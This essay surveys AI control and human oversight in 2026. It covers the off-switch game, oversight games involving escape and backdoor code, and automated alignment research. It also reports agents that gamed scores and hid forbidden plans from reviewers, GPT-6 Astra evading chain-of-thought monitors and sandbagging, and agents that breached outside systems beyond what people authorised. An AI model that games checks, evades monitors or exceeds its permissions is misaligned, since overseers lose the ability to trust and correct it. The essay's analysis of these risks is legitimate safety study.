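Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks developers can build machines that won't resist being switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it, because a person who tries to switch it off probably has information it lacks.

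Russell and his colleagues turned this into a simple model called the off-switch game. A machine has a plan whose value to people, *U*, it doesn't know. Doing nothing is worth 0 and acting is worth the average of *U*. If the machine asks someone who knows *U*, she approves the plan only when *U* is above 0, so asking is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)]

which is never less than the other two options.

Suppose a laboratory AI thinks a batch of tests has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40% chance of costing it 10. Running the tests without asking is worth 2 on average, while asking a reviewer who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because she would block the tests if they were bad. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, asking is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the AI should still ask if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the AI is 99% sure that the tests are worthwhile,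 acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10*q*, so it should act without asking any reviewer who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

The machine therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, which does no harm if it has learnt people's preferences correctly. But if its designers gave it a faulty picture of those preferences, it may become confidently wrong and stop deferring when people most need to correct it. Russell's proposal also leaves open how to weigh the preferences of people who disagree, and what to infer when people act against their own interests. Developers train today's frontier models mainly to predict text and earn rewards, and nobody has shown that this produces the uncertainty about people's preferences that his proposal requires.

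### How well weaker models supervise stronger ones

Another approach is to have AI help with supervision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the design of procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In one such procedure, called debate, two capable models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides which side is right.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works when the overseer falls further behind. They had language models play four games, each with a guard and an opponent trying to evade it, and gave every model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. A guard rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

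*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, which is odds of 10 to 1 against. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then worked out how general ability translated into skill at each game, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable in general.

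| Game | What the guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap | What happens as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% | Detection improves faster than deception |
| Debate | A judge picks the debater who is right | 51.7% | Judges improve and debaters barely do |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improve faster than reviewers |
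| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Monitors improve and escaping AIs barely do |

All four results are poor. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The trends are more encouraging. In three of the games, extra intelligence helped the guard more than its opponent. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable attackers were better at writing flaws that worked, but not at hiding them.

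These success rates assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Suppose that in one game a guard has a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Supervising a model 400 points more capable in a single step would succeed 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 91% of the time, and both would succeed 83% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall rate falls to 80% because there are more chances to fail. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't seem to help.

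Aguirre objects to such a chain. In his example, a fern charms a first grader, who writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step might seem to work, but the company would do what the fern wanted only if its chief executive happened to care about ferns. In Engels and colleagues' terms, a guard can win its game without making its opponent trustworthy, yet the next step relies on that opponent.

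Repeated risks also add up. If each new generation of AI brings a probability *p* of losing control permanently, people have an even chance of still being in control after

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

generations. With a 10% risk each time, that is between six and seven generations. It would take more than three years if a new generation arrived every six months, but less than seven months if one arrived every month.

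Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and these games can't determine it. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that learnt to deceive in training might behave differently. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Automated alignment research

Since then, researchers have tested whether AI can improve methods of supervision. The study in which Claude scored 97% on an open safety problem, against 23% for human researchers, was about training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats this as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the stronger model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, recovering 97% of that gap would bring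 the stronger model to about 79%, and recovering 23% would bring it to about 65%. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the work in five days for $18,000. But *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, an online summary, adds that some copies repeatedly gamed the scoring and that the gains didn't carry over to other settings.

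A broader study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, the researchers picked a small model that showed it and gave five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to train the fault away. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. The researchers showed the copies their scores on several tests but never the questions, and kept another test secret from them. A separate monitor read the copies' code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.

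For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, according to Anthropic, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison is unfair to the 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop their ideas but couldn't revise them after seeing results, while Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study is better evidence that Claude can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Some fixes may also have made the models less useful. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by about ten points or more, and the check on side effects could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points.

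In the part of the study most relevant to the fourth premise, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's result is impressive, but it was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Supervising a vastly more capable system could be much harder.

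Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fault that somebody can already measure, so it can't fix one that nobody has noticed. Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to study than ones that show up in a short test. The researchers also confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was retraining the same model to get a luckier score, but some copies tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported involved cheating. A model that tried harder might hide its cheating better.

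### A model that is harder to monitor

Developers can catch many faults by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

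OpenAI had earlier found it reassuring that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Forkast reports that on a measure of this ability, Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and hide some acts of sabotage.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI says its standard tests showed a decline too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so Astra may be able to hide only misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. If so, monitors could still catch an elaborate plan, because Astra would have to write much of it out.

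OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases, while Astra was flagged 40 times. If the monitors still caught 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If they caught only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The truth may well be closer to the first case, because monitors can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and actions are harder to disguise. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, argues that some of OpenAI's alignment claims are unjustified and that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs.

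Future designs may make monitoring even harder. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning before it produces any text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other developers taking the technique further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A developer that gave up such a design might lose some efficiency but would keep one of the few direct ways to see what its models are doing.

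### When agents reached real systems

At least three times in 2026, agents went beyond what people had authorised and reached real systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and news reports by Anadolu Agency and Press Trust of India.

| Developer | What people authorised | What happened | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A hacking test in an environment meant to be isolated | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring |
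| Anthropic, from April | Cybersecurity tests, which turned out to be misconfigured | Claude models breached three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | New tests before release |
| OpenAI, September | A training run with restricted internet access | An agent got past the restriction and consulted an outside chatbot | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | OpenAI stopped the run and repaired its systems |

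METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. A goal as ordinary as a good score was enough to produce a serious attack, even without a desire for power or freedom.

OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended on 13 July, and by then the victim had gone public. OpenAI then required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra or hacking models, and kept many projects on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

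Anthropic could not find a single cause for its own incidents. Its audits before release had not revealed such serious misbehaviour, so it added tests for it, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The audits' failure is a serious problem for automated alignment research, because Claude can train away the faults that tests and audits reveal, but Anthropic learnt about this one from real breaches.

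### Impossible, unproven or late

People who say that nobody can control superintelligence may mean that control is impossible, that nobody has shown how to do it, or that the methods will arrive too late. The arguments for impossibility are the weakest. The halting problem rules out a perfect check on every program, but developers can choose which programs to run, and Aguirre himself allows that verified systems might make control possible. This doesn't make control likely, but it makes a permanent ban hard to justify on the grounds of impossibility alone.

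Few people dispute that control remains unproven. The supervision methods in Engels and colleagues' games usually failed against much stronger models, Russell's machines exist mainly in theory, and the best result from automated research involved two models of nearly equal ability. Anyone who thinks developers should demonstrate control before they build a superintelligence can therefore object to building one now without showing that control is impossible.

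The events of 2026 fit the third claim best. Repairs took days or weeks and often worked, but they came after the damage, and monitoring got harder as models improved. Safety could still catch up if automated researchers learn to find unfamiliar faults as well as fix known ones, and slower progress in capabilities would give them more time.

This third claim alone is enough to support the argument against steering. If competition makes developers build a superintelligence before they can control it, it hardly matters that they could have learnt how in another ten years. Developers could measure whether they are falling behind by planting known faults in each new model and recording what share their monitors and reviewers catch. If that share fell from 90% to 70% between generations, they would have good reason to delay the next model.

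## Human decisions when AI does most of the work

People can keep the final say over AI's work and still have little influence on it. If agents write the code, run the experiments and draft the plans, their supervisors may keep approving every important decision long after they lose the ability to judge them. Their approval makes little difference if they would have said yes to almost anything.

### Formal and effective authority

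A person has formal authority over a decision if the rules require her approval. She has effective authority if she knows enough to recognize a bad proposal and can stop it by refusing. Setting the goals, which means deciding what the work is for, is a separate power.

Suppose a research manager must approve the next day's experiments every evening. She has 20 minutes to review a list of 300, and refusing would leave thousands of chips idle overnight. She has formal authority but very little effective authority, even if she chose the project's goal herself. OpenAI's leaders had much more effective authority when they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because test results gave them a reason to refuse and the model stayed off the market.

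A goal also leaves many choices to the agents. Agents told to make a model better at research could try thousands of different training runs, some of which would make the model harder to monitor. If the manager can't tell which runs those are, she has no real say in how easy the model will be to monitor.

Laws and company rules can require someone's approval more easily than they can ensure that the approval is informed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the Act's approach ill-suited to agents that operate largely without people. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve the work but not to understand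 it.

### Who decided what at Atria Dawn

In *Atria Dawn* (2026), Guo, Gui and colleagues recorded in unusual detail who makes the decisions in AI research. Their Chinese team used AI agents extensively to build Atria Dawn Preview, a model for scientific research and engineering. They analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, along with the agents' logs.

People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters. But in 55.4% of method decisions, a person selected an option that AI had proposed. People both proposed and selected the option in only about 30% of method decisions, compared with about three-quarters of goal decisions.

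Meanwhile, from 7 August to 4 September 2026, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. People could still have made most of the final choices, because a single choice can set off any number of actions. A researcher who gave ten prompts a day would have set off 110 actions at the start of the period and 285 at the end. She could have made the same share of the decisions throughout, but each would have rested on about two and a half times as much agent work.

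Guo and colleagues therefore don't treat the higher ratio as a sign that agents have become more autonomous. But they worry that each decision now depends on more agent work than one person can inspect closely, and that human involvement could become a "placebo".

Some of the evidence suggests that people still had effective authority and weren't just approving work without reading it. In 76% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, work resumed after a person stepped in, usually by supplying missing context, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. More than half of the agents' main outputs needed substantive revisions.

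Other results are less reassuring. Many researchers let agents act without asking permission so that long jobs wouldn't stall, and the team admits that convenience, not a deliberate decision, determined how much authority the agents had. Participants also rated a third of the tasks they completed with AI as infeasible without it. They chose the goal in 95% of those tasks, which the team takes as evidence that relying on AI doesn't mean giving up the final decision. But choosing the goal is probably the easiest power to keep. A researcher who needed AI because she lacked time could still check the result, but one who lacked the knowledge to do the task might not be able to.

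The figures on decisions come from the developers' own reports. People may remember making a choice when they only accepted a suggestion. The paper doesn't include the questionnaire, so we can't tell what participants counted as a final choice. They also couldn't report choices they never noticed. Suppose that for every 100 method decisions in the records, agents made another 400 small ones, such as which failed runs to leave out, without mentioning them. People would then have made about 17% of all the decisions instead of 85.5%.

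The ratio of actions to prompts comes from logs rather than anyone's memory, but it covers only 22 people over four weeks. Planting known faults among the agents' proposals, as developers could do to test their monitors, would be a better test of effective authority.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Programmers traditionally review one another's code before adding it to a product, so their records show what happens when AI increases the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The engineers roughly reached that target after ten months.

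| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages apply to the same periods as the totals, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

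The extra code didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and follow-up bug fixes showed no sign of trouble. AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people would have caught. But reversals and bug fixes wouldn't reveal security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that becomes hard to maintain after a few years. The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on how much its engineers could spend on it, so other companies may see less extra output and less strain on reviewers.

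Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin and colleagues found that by mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on changes with detectable AI use as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation unless much of it went undetected. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that people often steer the agent that wrote a change instead of reviewing the change independently.

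Some people who build frontier models have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He thought researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive.

### What 100 checks a day can achieve

An invented example shows how quickly people could fall behind. Suppose a laboratory's agents make 100 research decisions a day and its reviewers can check 100. If output doubles every four months and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share they can check after *t* months is

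1 / 2^(*t*/4)

After a year the agents make 800 decisions a day, and people check 12.5% of them. After two years people check 1.6%. To keep checking everything, the laboratory would need eight times as many reviewers after one year and 64 times as many after two. A waiting period between new models would give reviewers time to study each model, but it wouldn't reduce the number of decisions the agents make each day unless the agents also stopped work.

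Now suppose that after the first year 2% of decisions are faulty, or 16 a day, and reviewers recognise every fault they see. They could spend their 100 checks in several ways:

| How reviewers spend 100 checks | Faults found per day, out of 16 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 2 | A single disastrous decision has an 87.5% chance of getting through |
| All 80 high-stakes decisions and 20 others at random | 2, including every high-stakes one | Someone has to know in advance which decisions are high-stakes |
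| 90 decisions that an AI reviewer flags and 10 others at random | 12 | People rarely see what the AI reviewer misses |

Random sampling is a good way to find a widespread problem. With 16 faults a day, reviewers have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one on the first day, and could then stop the agents and look for the cause. But sampling is a poor way to stop a single decision that can't be reversed, such as releasing a model's weights.

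Checking the high-stakes decisions first solves that problem for a while. If a tenth of the decisions are high-stakes, the reviewers can check all of those until the agents make 1,000 decisions a day, which happens less than six weeks after the end of the first year. The laboratory would then need more reviewers or a stricter definition of "high-stakes".

AI-assisted review finds the most faults. The table assumes that the AI reviewer flags three-quarters of the faulty decisions and a tenth of the sound ones. It still misses four faults a day, and if people checked ten decisions at random each day, they would find one of those faults about every two and a half weeks. They would therefore be slow to notice a blind spot in the AI reviewer, especially if it was a copy of the model it was reviewing. In Engels and colleagues' games, weak overseers usually failed against much stronger models, so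 the AI reviewer might also catch a smaller share of faults as the agents improved.

AI review doesn't necessarily make people's work manageable either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational reported that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand the work instead of checking every decision. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

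If a fraction *f* of the work would fail such an audit, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *d* is

ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, a company would need 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. These audits would measure effective authority fairly directly, and their number wouldn't have to grow with the agents' output. But no company has tried them, and a developer that stopped work until its staff understood it would fall behind one that didn't.

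### How oversight weakens the overseer

These calculations assume that reviewers stay equally good at recognising faults. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they get worse, because long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when the machine fails.

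Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies. Research found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users who have to approve one request after another report that they stop paying close attention. Studies in several fields have also linked sustained AI use to weaker skills and less critical thinking.

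A randomised experiment that Bodkin and colleagues describe gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. But the experiment studied beginners, and an expert who has reviewed code for 20 years may lose her skills much more slowly.

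Mitchell and colleagues go further and conclude that today's agents leave their overseers unable to oversee them. They blame the design of the agents, which produce long records too quickly for anyone to read and ask for approval when the process requires it, whether or not the user has followed what happened. They also warn of a feedback loop, because careless approvals will reward careless work if a developer trains its next model on users' approvals. This is plausible, but its importance depends on how much weight developers give to such approvals.

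The remedies they suggest include pauses that make users think at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, rotating people between jobs, and regular practice without AI. These could make each check more reliable, but they can't make up for an eightfold increase in output, and some would reduce the number of checks a person can do in a day.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The same loss of influence could occur across a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or any sudden jump in capability. Their argument runs as follows:

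1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these institutions need their work.
3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
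4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss in one area causes losses in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that protect workers.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and in the worst case unable to secure what they need to live.

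This result can come about without anyone wanting it, because each decision can look sensible to the people making it. A company replaces its analysts because a rival has done so, and a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of American output. If output grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, people could buy twice as much but would direct only 14% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

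This argument matters for steering because it applies even if people can direct more capable systems. Every AI could do exactly what its owner asked, and people as a whole could still lose their influence over where society goes.

### Owners, voters and assistants

One objection is that people will still own the companies. If most adults held shares in AI businesses, for example through pension funds, they would receive income without working and could vote to replace the directors. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous, but they still expect people to have less say in economic decisions. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers, and they can step in only if they understand enough to know when something is wrong. Ownership is also very unequal, so it might preserve only the influence of a rich minority.

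Votes are more equal, and they don't depend on having a job. Pensioners have much political influence in many democracies, although most of them no longer work. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, which wouldn't be true if hardly anyone worked. Oil states are also comparable, though imperfectly, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Several are absolute monarchies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, though Norway has also continued to need its people's work.

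In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice changes, argue about what they mean and organise against them, so he expects conflict and reversals instead of a smooth decline. The local moratoria on data centres and the mass petition against superintelligence support his view, since both came well before AI had replaced most workers. But strikes are much less effective once an employer can run the business without the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve more while institutions still need people, but the danger is also easier to dismiss then.

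Finally, everyone might have an aligned AI assistant to look after their interests. It could go through the 800 decisions its owner has no time to read, explain the three that affect her, and warn her when a company or government was acting against her. That would give many people more effective authority than they have today, provided the assistant served them rather than the company that sold it.

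Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reply in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that assistants can each serve their owners well and still produce a result that everyone dislikes. They imagine AI systems that make false restaurant bookings to improve their owners' chances of getting a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and on a busy Friday fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner. A fee for cancelled bookings might solve the problem. An assistant could suggest that rule to its owner, but she would still have to persuade other people to adopt it.
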